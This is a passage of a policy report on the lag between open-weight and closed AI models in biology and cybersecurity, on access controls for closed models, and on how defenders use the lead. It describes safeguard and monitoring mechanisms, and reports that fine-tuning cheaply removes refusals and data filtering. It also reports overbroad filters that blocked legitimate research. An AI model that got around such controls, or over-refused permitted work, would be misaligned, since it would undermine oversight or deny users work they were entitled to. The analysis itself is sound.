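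The most direct evidence comes from ordinary research tasks. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* found that Kimi K3 performed at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6 on nearly all of the company's tests in drug development and biological data analysis. Kimi K3's weights were released in late July, between five and six months after Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. On another benign biology benchmark, Vals AI counted 74 wrong answers from Kimi K3, about as many as from GPT-5.6 Sol (78) but more than from the best closed models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 (56 each).

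SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* also gives a figure of about four months. This figure probably describes the gap in general ability, not in biology, because the accompanying paper, *BioTIER* (2026), cites Epoch AI's four-month estimate of the general gap.

### Willingness to answer

Separately from its capability tests, CAISI measured how fully several models answered a private set of sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them, and in more detail, than the US models did, but it answered fewer than other Chinese models. The US models had their providers' outer filters switched on, as they would for an ordinary customer.

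CAISI states that this test measures "compliance and detail, not accuracy". It scored detail by counting the relevant keywords in each answer. An answer that used the right terms could therefore score well even if it contained a fatal mistake. The result shows that it is easier to get an answer from GLM-5.2 than from a US model, but not that the answer would work or that GLM-5.2 knows more biology.

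SecureBio's BioTIER test measures refusals on 398 high-risk requests and 144 harmless ones. SecureBio tested 52 open and closed models and found that the most cautious refused nearly all of the high-risk requests, while every open-weight model refused fewer than half. Reflection AI later measured higher refusal rates for three open-weight models: 61.3% for gpt-oss-120b, 64.6% for Beam and 77.1% for Muse Glimmer. Beam still answered 97.2% of the harmless requests. However, retraining can remove a model's tendency to refuse.

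### Trials with novices

The best way to find out whether a model helps someone is to compare people who have it with people who don't. Two such trials from early 2026 used closed models from mid-2025 and got very different results.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, some lasting up to 13 hours. Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't using the models' full abilities.

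*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together represent the production of a virus. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

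In the group with models, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without them. The difference could easily be due to chance. The group with models had access to o3, which METR (2026) notes had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

The models may still have helped a little. On the cell culture task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because so few people finished the core tasks, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing them.

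The two trials used many of the same models, so their results probably differ mainly because the work differed. A novice can copy a correct answer from a screen but still has to learn to handle cells and equipment, and may not recognise bad advice. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

These results are a rough guide to open-weight models that have since reached the level of the closed models tested, and a rougher one to stronger models such as Kimi K3. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends new trials every six months, and adds that researchers do not yet know whether such trials overstate or understate real effects.

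Only one of these trials tested current open-weight models. Reflection AI gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to write a plan for producing a dangerous virus. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3. An expert scored the plans, and nobody did any laboratory work. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, and without that person the Kimi K3 average would have been about 1.1.

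Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial cannot support that conclusion, because it had far too few participants and no group working without a model. The many zeros do suggest that a model can outscore experts on a knowledge test without being a reliable guide for a beginner. The one high score could be luck or could mean that an unusually capable user gets much more out of the same model.

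### Specialised biological models

Some biological models learn from the sequences of proteins or DNA instead of ordinary text. They can predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release the models' weights, and some have excluded data on certain viruses from training to limit misuse.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested this precaution by training otherwise identical models with and without viral proteins. In the largest model, excluding viral proteins lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in those proteins by 0.124, and hardly affected predictions for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing data restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing. The cost rose with model size, but it would have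 to be vastly higher to stop a determined user who had the data.

An earlier study, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025), found a less complete recovery. The researchers fine-tuned Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had excluded many viruses from its training data. The model quickly improved on viruses closely related to those in the new training data, but much less on distant ones. The correlation between its predictions and measured mutation effects rose from 0.034 to 0.164, which is still weak. The effects of filtering lasted longer under retraining in the general language models studied in *Deep Ignorance* (2025).

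In both studies of specialised models, the recovered ability was prediction on a computer. Someone would still have to make and test whatever a model suggested. The gap between open and closed models may develop differently in biology, because good biological data are scarce and expensive to collect. In its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), NTI expects differences in data to widen the gap.

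### Whether the cyber lag carries over

UK AISI estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber. The two rough estimates for biology are similar, at a little under four months for gpt-oss and between five and six for Kimi K3. But two estimates that rely so heavily on harmless tasks and question sets can't establish that the lags are the same. Dborin found that the lag shrank in coding while growing in most other subjects, which is a reason to expect a difference. Developers of open-weight models train heavily on programming, which also helps with hacking, and have less commercial reason to train on laboratory biology.

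Even if open models lagged closed ones by the same amount in biology as in cybersecurity, the lag would have different implications. An attacker can easily retry a failed exploit, but a failed experiment can waste days and materials, so extra attempts by a model don't make up for its mistakes in the same way.

Laboratory skill can also matter more than the choice of model. Suppose an open-weight model gives a novice an 80% chance of a sound plan and a closed model gives 90%, but only 5% of novices could carry the plan out. The overall chance of success is then 4.0% with the open-weight model and 4.5% with the closed one. Doubling the share of novices who could carry out the plan would raise the first figure to 8.0%. However, even small probabilities matter for a harm this severe.

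The physical barrier may also weaken. NTI still regarded laboratory work as a significant constraint in spring 2026, but SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that models are becoming useful across more of the process, including laboratory troubleshooting. The barrier is much lower for a trained biologist, who may lack only the specialised knowledge that a model can supply. The novice trials did not test such people, and GovAI wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts.

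## How access to closed models is restricted

Developers limit who can use their strongest closed models, and for what, mainly because of the models' abilities in hacking and biology. Developers can train any model, including a downloadable one, to refuse certain requests, but they can enforce the other controls in the table only while they keep the weights private and customers use the model through a service they control.

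| Control, from loosest to tightest | What the developer looks at | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The conversation | An explanation or partial help |
| Filter | The request and the answer | No answer, or one from a weaker model |
| Monitoring and bans | An account's activity over time | Normal service until the developer closes the account |
| Identity check | Identity documents | Features that unverified users lack |
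| Trusted access | Identity, type of work and security | Fewer refusals and blocks in one field |
| Release to named partners | How much damage an attack on the partner could do | A model that the public cannot use |
| No release | The developer's own tests | Nothing |

The developer decides in every case, though the US government now takes part in a few. Most closed services combine several of these controls.

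### Refusals and filters

Refusals cost the developer almost nothing, but the model must decide whether to refuse from the conversation alone. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its own network, may send the same request as a criminal, and the model cannot check which of them sent it.

A filter is separate software, usually a smaller AI model called a classifier, that flags requests or answers on restricted subjects. On Fable 5.2, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Companies that build their own products on the model must set up this fallback themselves. Because the customer still gets an answer, a mistaken flag does less harm than it would if the request were blocked.

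For exploit work, though, the fallback model, Opus 4.8, may be weaker than GLM-5.3, which anyone can download. Z.ai reported a much higher ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 than CAISI measured for Opus 4.8, although the two set-ups may not be comparable.

Deciding what to flag is hard because the same work, such as growing a dangerous pathogen, can be a step towards a weapon or a live vaccine. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with a filter that caught almost all biology requests, because building a more precise one first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that AI researchers objected when they learned of the rerouting.

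By August, Anthropic had rewritten the rules for what the classifier catches and retrained it. In the company's tests, this cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Most questions about symptoms or laboratory results now reach Fable 5, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Anthropic accepts that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional drug development.

Even a good filter will mostly flag harmless requests, because harmful ones are rare. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a filter catches 99 of them but also flags 1% of the rest. It flags about 10,100 requests, 99% of them harmless. If the developer cuts the number of flags by 85% without missing any more harmful requests, about 1,500 remain, and 93% are still harmless.

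Filters also miss some harmful requests, and determined users can sometimes get past both filters and refusals.

### Accounts and identity

Monitoring can catch what a filter misses, because a serious attack usually takes many requests. Suppose software has a 5% chance of noticing each harmful request, independently of the others. Over 50 requests from one account, the chance that it notices at least one is

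1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

Developers have to store conversations to review an account's past activity. For this purpose, Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default.

A ban comes only after misuse has begun, and a banned customer may return under another name. The three Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of distillation in February 2026 allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with an average of about 670 exchanges each. Closing any one account would therefore have achieved very little.

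Identity checks make replacement accounts harder to get. Anthropic requires a government photo ID and a live selfie for some features, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*. An outside company, Persona, carries out the check, and Anthropic may ban accounts that fail the check or connect from places it does not serve. But verifying someone's identity does not reveal what they intend to do, and criminals can steal a verified customer's account.

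### One model at two levels of access

Anthropic sells its most capable model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) states that both names refer to the same underlying model, sold at the same price. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards and is open to ordinary paying customers, while Mythos 5.2 is for approved applicants in cybersecurity or biomedical research.

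Security professionals apply through a scheme that Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes in detail. Since October 2026 it has had three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks on networks, building exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
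| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

All applicants must prove who they are and describe their work. The two higher tiers require much more. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can get Red Team Access only if its business registration is at least a year old, it publishes information about its services, and at least two of its testers hold certificates in offensive security. It must also supply evidence of recent work, such as a redacted report. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

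Approval relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards. The biology filters stay on, and biologists apply to a separate programme. Some uses, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, remain forbidden in every tier.

An approved security company also needs separate permission from Anthropic to use the model for clients. Usually, the company's own staff operate the model, and clients see only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let the company's customers prompt the model directly.

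Each new member adds to the risk that someone misuses the access or loses control of it. If each organisation independently had a 1% chance per year of letting an attacker in, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be about 40% with 50 members and 87% with 200. Anthropic therefore requires members to replace their API keys (the passwords that programs use to reach the model) at least every seven days, and plans to stop accepting these keys for Defense Access on December 15, 2026. For many of its other security requirements, such as background checks on staff, it relies on the applicant's own statement.

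The scheme can also hinder honest users. Anthropic warns that approved customers may still be refused or blocked when doing permitted work, and that Red Team reviews are taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand.

OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes it as a two-tier system in which OpenAI vets security researchers and organisations before giving them models that could speed up their defensive work. OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users and has since offered them GPT-5.6-Cyber. In biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that already have a contract with the company. OpenAI considers factors including their biosafety and security controls before granting access.

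### Release to named partners

Anthropic at first chose the users of Mythos Preview itself and took no applications from the general public. *Project Glasswing* (2026), published by Anthropic on April 7, named 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. After using up their free credits, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, about three times what Mythos 5.2 costs now.

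In June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access.

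A short list is easier to supervise, but it leaves out most of the people who need the model. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need access to the most advanced cyber tools, around a thousand times as many as it had admitted. Choosing who gets access also gives one company a lot of influence over a whole industry. Axios reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

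Anthropic gradually widened access. In August it offered defenders Mythos 5's capabilities through security companies' products, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). In October it moved the Glasswing members into the Specialized Access tier, which other organisations can apply to join.

### Holding a model back

A developer can also withhold a model from the public, but that decision may not last long. In April 2026 Anthropic had no plans to release Mythos Preview generally. On June 2 it wrote that it did not have safeguards robust enough for a general release of a model with such hacking abilities, and that it knew of no other developer that did. A week later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public.

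Fable 5's broad filters probably explain the apparent contradiction. Anthropic had wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, but launched with much less precise ones. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that Fable 5 might refuse some legitimate security work.

Anthropic has since decided that its filters are not good enough for its next models. In an essay on November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause applies only to general release, so approved users might still get a new model before the public does. Anthropic has not said how good the filters have to be, so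 outsiders cannot tell when the pause should end.

The same essay announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Some news reports confused this delay with the release pause. The training delay is meant to improve alignment and the security of the weights (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

Withholding a model from release leaves some risks in place. Someone could steal the weights, and the developer's own staff can usually still use the model. Anthropic limited internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Withholding a model also prevents outside defenders from using it.

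### Government access before release

President Trump signed an executive order on AI security, which CyberScoop called "scaled-back", on June 2, 2026, within hours of the Glasswing expansion. Under the order, developers can give US national security agencies access to their most cyber-capable models up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order does not let the government approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). OpenAI said it would take part, according to *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026).

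Outsiders cannot tell how capable a model must be for the framework to cover it, or whether the framework applies to open-weight releases. The White House finalised the framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details.

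The government has more influence in practice than the order gives it. It helps decide who gets Specialized Access, and ten days after the order, it used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its newest models.

A separate agreement from September covers developers' own precautions, such as independent audits and internal controls. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Amazon, which released Ergo two months later, did not sign.

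Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that developers should not decide how widely a model is available. Developers can act quickly, but nobody independent checks their decisions. Legal thresholds carry more authority but are slow to change and imprecise. Toh and Jain would give the job to independent bodies such as national AI safety institutes. Such a body would have no product to sell, but it would need enough expert staff to keep up with new models released every few weeks.

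### What restrictions do besides delay

Restrictions can be useful even if they do not delay an attacker for long, partly because they create a record of what people did. If investigators find that a model was used in an attack, the developer may be able to trace that use to an account, and in a trusted-access programme to a verified organisation. However, the conversations may be deleted after 30 days, and some customers have an exemption that lets them use the models without any data being stored.

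Restrictions also raise the skill and money that misuse requires. Someone posing as a testing firm would need a business with a year's history, certified staff and plausible past work. That would put off most petty criminals, but a foreign intelligence service could afford to set up a real company. The checks therefore protect better against many less capable attackers than against a few very capable ones.

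Finally, a developer that keeps the weights can correct its mistakes. When Anthropic narrowed its biology filter in August, the change applied to every Fable 5 customer, and Anthropic could widen the filter again in the same way. It can also withdraw a verified user's access at any time. But these measures can only prevent further misuse, since Anthropic cannot take back an exploit that a customer has already built.

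## What a few months of restricted access can protect

Access controls on closed models may hold attackers back only until a comparable open-weight model appears. That delay is still useful if defenders use it to repair flaws, replace weak systems or plan for attacks. How much it protects depends on how much of this work they finish before then.

### The case for a temporary lead

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) distinguishes policies that target the frontier from policies that target a fixed ability. Targeting the frontier, for example by tracking who trains the most powerful models, is feasible because only a few companies can afford the largest training runs. It gets harder every year to keep a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, from everyone who might misuse it, because an ability becomes much cheaper to reproduce once someone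 has achieved it. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium. Eventually officials would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner concludes that a permanent restriction would be intrusive and ineffective, but that a temporary one can help. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a frontier model gaining an ability and that ability becoming widely available. During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Much of the preparation doesn't involve AI. Toner's examples include training the operators of critical infrastructure, planning how to recover from a large cyberattack, and stockpiling protective equipment. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already urged this kind of adaptation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), because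 controlling who builds and uses AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

UK AISI applies a narrower version of the argument to cybersecurity. It describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before others get the same abilities without safeguards. Toner's buffer can start earlier, because people can begin preparing as soon as they can forecast an ability. Toner's two ways to lengthen the buffer are therefore to improve forecasting and to delay wide availability.

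Toner also warned that the buffer might be too short, particularly if AI advanced very quickly and several threats arrived together. In 2025 Toner said open equivalents arrive after "months or years". Most estimates now put the lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why abilities spread while the leaders stay ahead. Let i be the money a developer spends on computation for training, p the performance of the resulting model, and f the best available way of turning one into the other. Then at time t

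p = fₜ(i), and fₜ₊₁(i) > fₜ(i)

Each year, the same money buys better performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. The same performance also gets cheaper, which they call the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Suppose a dangerous ability costs $1 billion to develop at first, and the cost falls tenfold each year. A company with $100 million can develop it after one year, and a group with $1 million can after three. By then, $1 billion buys as much as $1 trillion would have bought at the start, so a leading developer that still spends $1 billion probably has newer abilities that nobody else can match. If those abilities are useful for defence, the leading developer can help protect people against the older ones.

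Open weights shorten this sequence. In the basic model, everyone has to train their own system. If the $100 million company publishes its weights, the small group gets the ability after one year instead of three, and needs only enough hardware to run the system.

Pilz and colleagues give two conditions in which a lead protects less. One is a performance ceiling, where better models are no longer more useful, so followers catch up and the leader has little extra ability to defend with. The other is an ability that favours attackers so strongly that even a better model can't counter it. They suggest biology as an example, since a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model helped design.

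### How much exposure a lag removes

A simple calculation shows how the value of a lag depends on the speed of defenders. Let exposure be the share of vulnerable systems that an attacker with the new ability could still exploit. It starts at 100% when a closed model first gains the ability. If defenders remove a constant proportion of the remaining exposure each month, the share left after a lag of L months is

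E = e^(−L/τ)

The time constant τ is the time defenders take to reduce exposure to about 37% of its initial level. A τ of 3 months might describe a company that repairs its own software and updates it automatically, while a τ of 36 months might describe a utility that can change equipment only during planned shutdowns. Both values and the results are illustrative.

| Lag | Exposure left if τ = 3 months | Exposure left if τ = 36 months |
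|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 26% | 89% |
| 7 months | 10% | 82% |

An extra month of lag is most useful to defenders whose τ is close to the lag itself. Extending the lag from 4 months to 5 removes another 8 percentage points of exposure if τ is 4 months, but only about 2 points if τ is 36 months. It removes almost nothing if τ is two weeks, because those defenders have already finished.

The formula assumes that all defenders have access to the closed model or its findings. If those without access own half of the vulnerable systems and repair nothing, 63% of exposure remains after four months with a τ of 3, instead of 26%. The formula also assumes that defenders start at once. If they spend the first two months deciding what to do, 51% remains. If an early forecast lets them start three months before the closed model arrives, a four-month lag gives them seven months to prepare, at least for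 work that doesn't require the model.

The lag also helps only against attackers who lack other means. A government with its own unreleased model, or a criminal who can use an older model on the same flaws, does not have to wait. Finally, the formula leaves out new flaws and treats the last repairs as no harder than the first, so it probably overstates how useful the lag is.

### What Project Glasswing repaired

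Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders such a lead. A month into the project, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs services for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox.

Outsiders can't see most of the partners' repairs. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that flaws a company finds in its own software and fixes quietly don't appear in any public count. The best evidence on delays comes from open-source software, which Anthropic itself scans with Mythos Preview and other Claude models. The May figures below come from Anthropic's update and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The November figures come from the dashboard Anthropic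 keeps (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates flagged by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

People have to do several things to turn a candidate flaw into a patch. For 1,862 of the 5,087 reports, an outside security firm first reproduced the flaw, judged its severity and wrote the report. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers without an independent check, so they may include more false alarms. The project's maintainers, who are often volunteers, then write and release a fix. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic says this review limits the pace, and that many confirmed flaws have yet to be reported. Maintainers are overloaded too, and by May some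 had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

In May, Anthropic wrote that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. That average probably covers only flaws that already had a patch, because the later totals show much slower patching. On May 22, maintainers had not patched 1,499 reported flaws. They released 532 more patches by November 2. Even if all 532 were for those 1,499 flaws, 967 would have remained after 5.4 months, which implies a τ of about 12 months. With that value, 72% of exposure remains after a four-month lag and 56% after seven.

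This estimate of τ is rough. Some of the patches must have fixed flaws reported after May, which would make τ longer. But some reports were false alarms, duplicates or bugs that maintainers chose not to fix, which would make τ shorter. If a fifth of the May reports needed no repair, τ falls to about nine months.

About a third of the 629 patches counted by November also came after an open-weight model had approached Mythos Preview at building exploits. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded 421 patches on Anthropic's dashboard in early September, soon after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights.

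The speed of repair depends heavily on who owns the code, and companies repairing their own were much faster. According to Anthropic, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they did not have to go through volunteer maintainers. Opus 4.7 is publicly available, so some of this work did not require a restricted model.

### Disputes over the Glasswing figures

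The security company VulnCheck interprets the same data more harshly. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixed flaws, with 15 added since September. According to Cornelißen, most of the difference arises because VulnCheck counts the flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, while the dashboard's 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers released a fix, even if they never replied to the report. By the dashboard's measure, maintainers added 208 patches in those two months. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and Anthropic sells the model that finds them, so each has a commercial interest in its own interpretation.

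Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which is evidence that other people are finding some of the flaws first. If other defenders can find the same flaws independently, attackers may be able to as well, and waiting months to report a flaw wastes part of the lead. VulnCheck also treats about 1,650 duplicates as a sign of independent discovery. This is probably a misreading, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings.

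The reported number of serious flaws may be too high. Of the flaws that both Claude and maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Maintainers of the file-transfer tool curl rejected 19 of 34 later reports outright. An inflated count exaggerates the benefit, and false alarms take volunteers' time away from real repairs.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objected to the May results because so few flaws had patches and Anthropic would not release the details. Some secrecy is justified because details of an unpatched flaw help attackers. Anthropic's policy is to publish the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch. Until then, it posts a digital fingerprint of each finding so outsiders can later check that the published details match.

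VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. This could mean that the flaws were not very dangerous, as VulnCheck concludes, or that defenders fixed them in time, so the number doesn't show how much Glasswing prevented.

### Weaknesses in widely used cryptography

A second case became public in December 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography now in use, and the companies withheld the findings as well as the models. Much of the internet's security depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA encryption, for example, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers into primes.

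On December 2 the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematical problems, chosen to resist future quantum computers. The notice, quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), mentioned recent discoveries disclosed by AI companies but did not describe them. A separate joint statement said that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the company had been briefed and advised people to worry about anything that uses RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography.

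Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed the discoveries in a joint statement. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They withheld their methods and the exact dates. They said the weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public, but did not explain whether that is because the attacks are still impractical or because nobody else knows how to carry them out.

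Both companies moved the deadline for replacing their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, with an earlier deadline for critical systems. The US and British authorities' wider goal is the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). The table compares these dates with the lag in cybersecurity, counting from the joint statement.

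| Event | Date | Months after December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A four-month lag ends | Early April 2027 | 4 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI finish their migration | By the end of June 2027 | Up to 7 |
| A seven-month lag ends | Early July 2027 | 7 |
| US and British target date | Start of 2031 | 49 |

Even two rich companies with full knowledge of the problem would need about as long as the upper estimate of the lag. Everyone else would be far behind. If organisations did the remaining work at a steady pace until 2031, they would finish 8% of it in four months and 14% in seven.

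The true deadline could be earlier than the table suggests, because the companies found the weaknesses "in recent months" and the lag had therefore already begun by December 5. If they found them in early September, a lag of four to seven months would end between early January and early April 2027. The deadline could also be later, because the cybersecurity lag compares publicly available models, while the companies found these weaknesses with unreleased models, which are further ahead. Nobody has published an estimate of the lag for cryptography research, so the cybersecurity lag is only a rough guide.

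Keeping methods for breaking encryption secret for a few months gives very little extra protection to data that has already been copied and must stay private for years. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt when they can. Replacing the cryptography in 2027 protects messages sent after that, but not copies of older messages already stored. A medical record sent in 2026 that must stay private for ten years is safe only if nobody who holds a copy can break the old encryption before 2036.

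The warning may also have shortened the lead. Researchers elsewhere now know that an AI model can find weaknesses in current methods, and Prince's remark suggests where to look. But without a warning, few organisations would have had a reason to hurry. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, a public warning without the details is a reasonable compromise, though it gives outsiders no way to judge how urgent the work is.

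The cryptography case has one big advantage over Glasswing in that the replacement already exists, so nobody has to triage thousands of reports or invent a repair for each one. The slow part is finding and changing every system that uses the old methods. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, stresses agility, the ability to swap one algorithm for another quickly. An organisation that builds this ability during the current migration will have a smaller τ if someone later finds a weakness in the new standards.

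### How a lead is wasted

A patch protects only the people who install it, and publishing one shows attackers where the flaw was. Defenders used to have more time to install patches. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott et al., 2026) reports that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch, and that in a 2020 analysis, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws. Mythos Preview built its first Firefox exploit from a published fix in under an hour, and its Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each.

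Even with Microsoft's automatic update service for organisations, a Windows update typically takes seven days to reach 90% of devices, and it forces a restart only on day 11. Defenders who publish many fixes just as open-weight models catch up with closed ones may therefore increase the danger for anyone who updates slowly. Open-weight models can now also turn some fixes into exploits, as Epoch AI showed with GLM-5.3 and Firefox.

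The exposure formula can include this extra step. Suppose writing the fix and installing it each have the same time constant τ, one after the other. The share still exposed is then

E = (1 + L/τ) e^(−L/τ)

With a τ of 3 months for each step, 62% of exposure remains after four months and 32% after seven, compared with 26% and 10% when repair is a single step. Finding flaws faster does not improve these figures. Money for maintainers, testing and installation will often get more out of a lead than another round of scanning.

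Some of that money has started to arrive. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. In September, the blogger jyn still thought the greatest risk was "a heap of untriaged warnings that never get fixed".

Keeping a flaw secret during repairs also protects users less than it used to. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can build exploits from public clues about a flaw before the flaw is officially announced. An open-source project that discusses a repair in public may reveal the flaw weeks before users can install the fix.

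The simplest way for organisations to lose the time that restricted access gives them is to start preparing late. On August 27, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights the next day. Open-weight models were still behind closed ones at long attacks, so some preparation time was left. But any organisation that first heard of the problem from the warning had missed most of the period when closed models were ahead at building exploits.

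### Hospitals, utilities and other slow sectors

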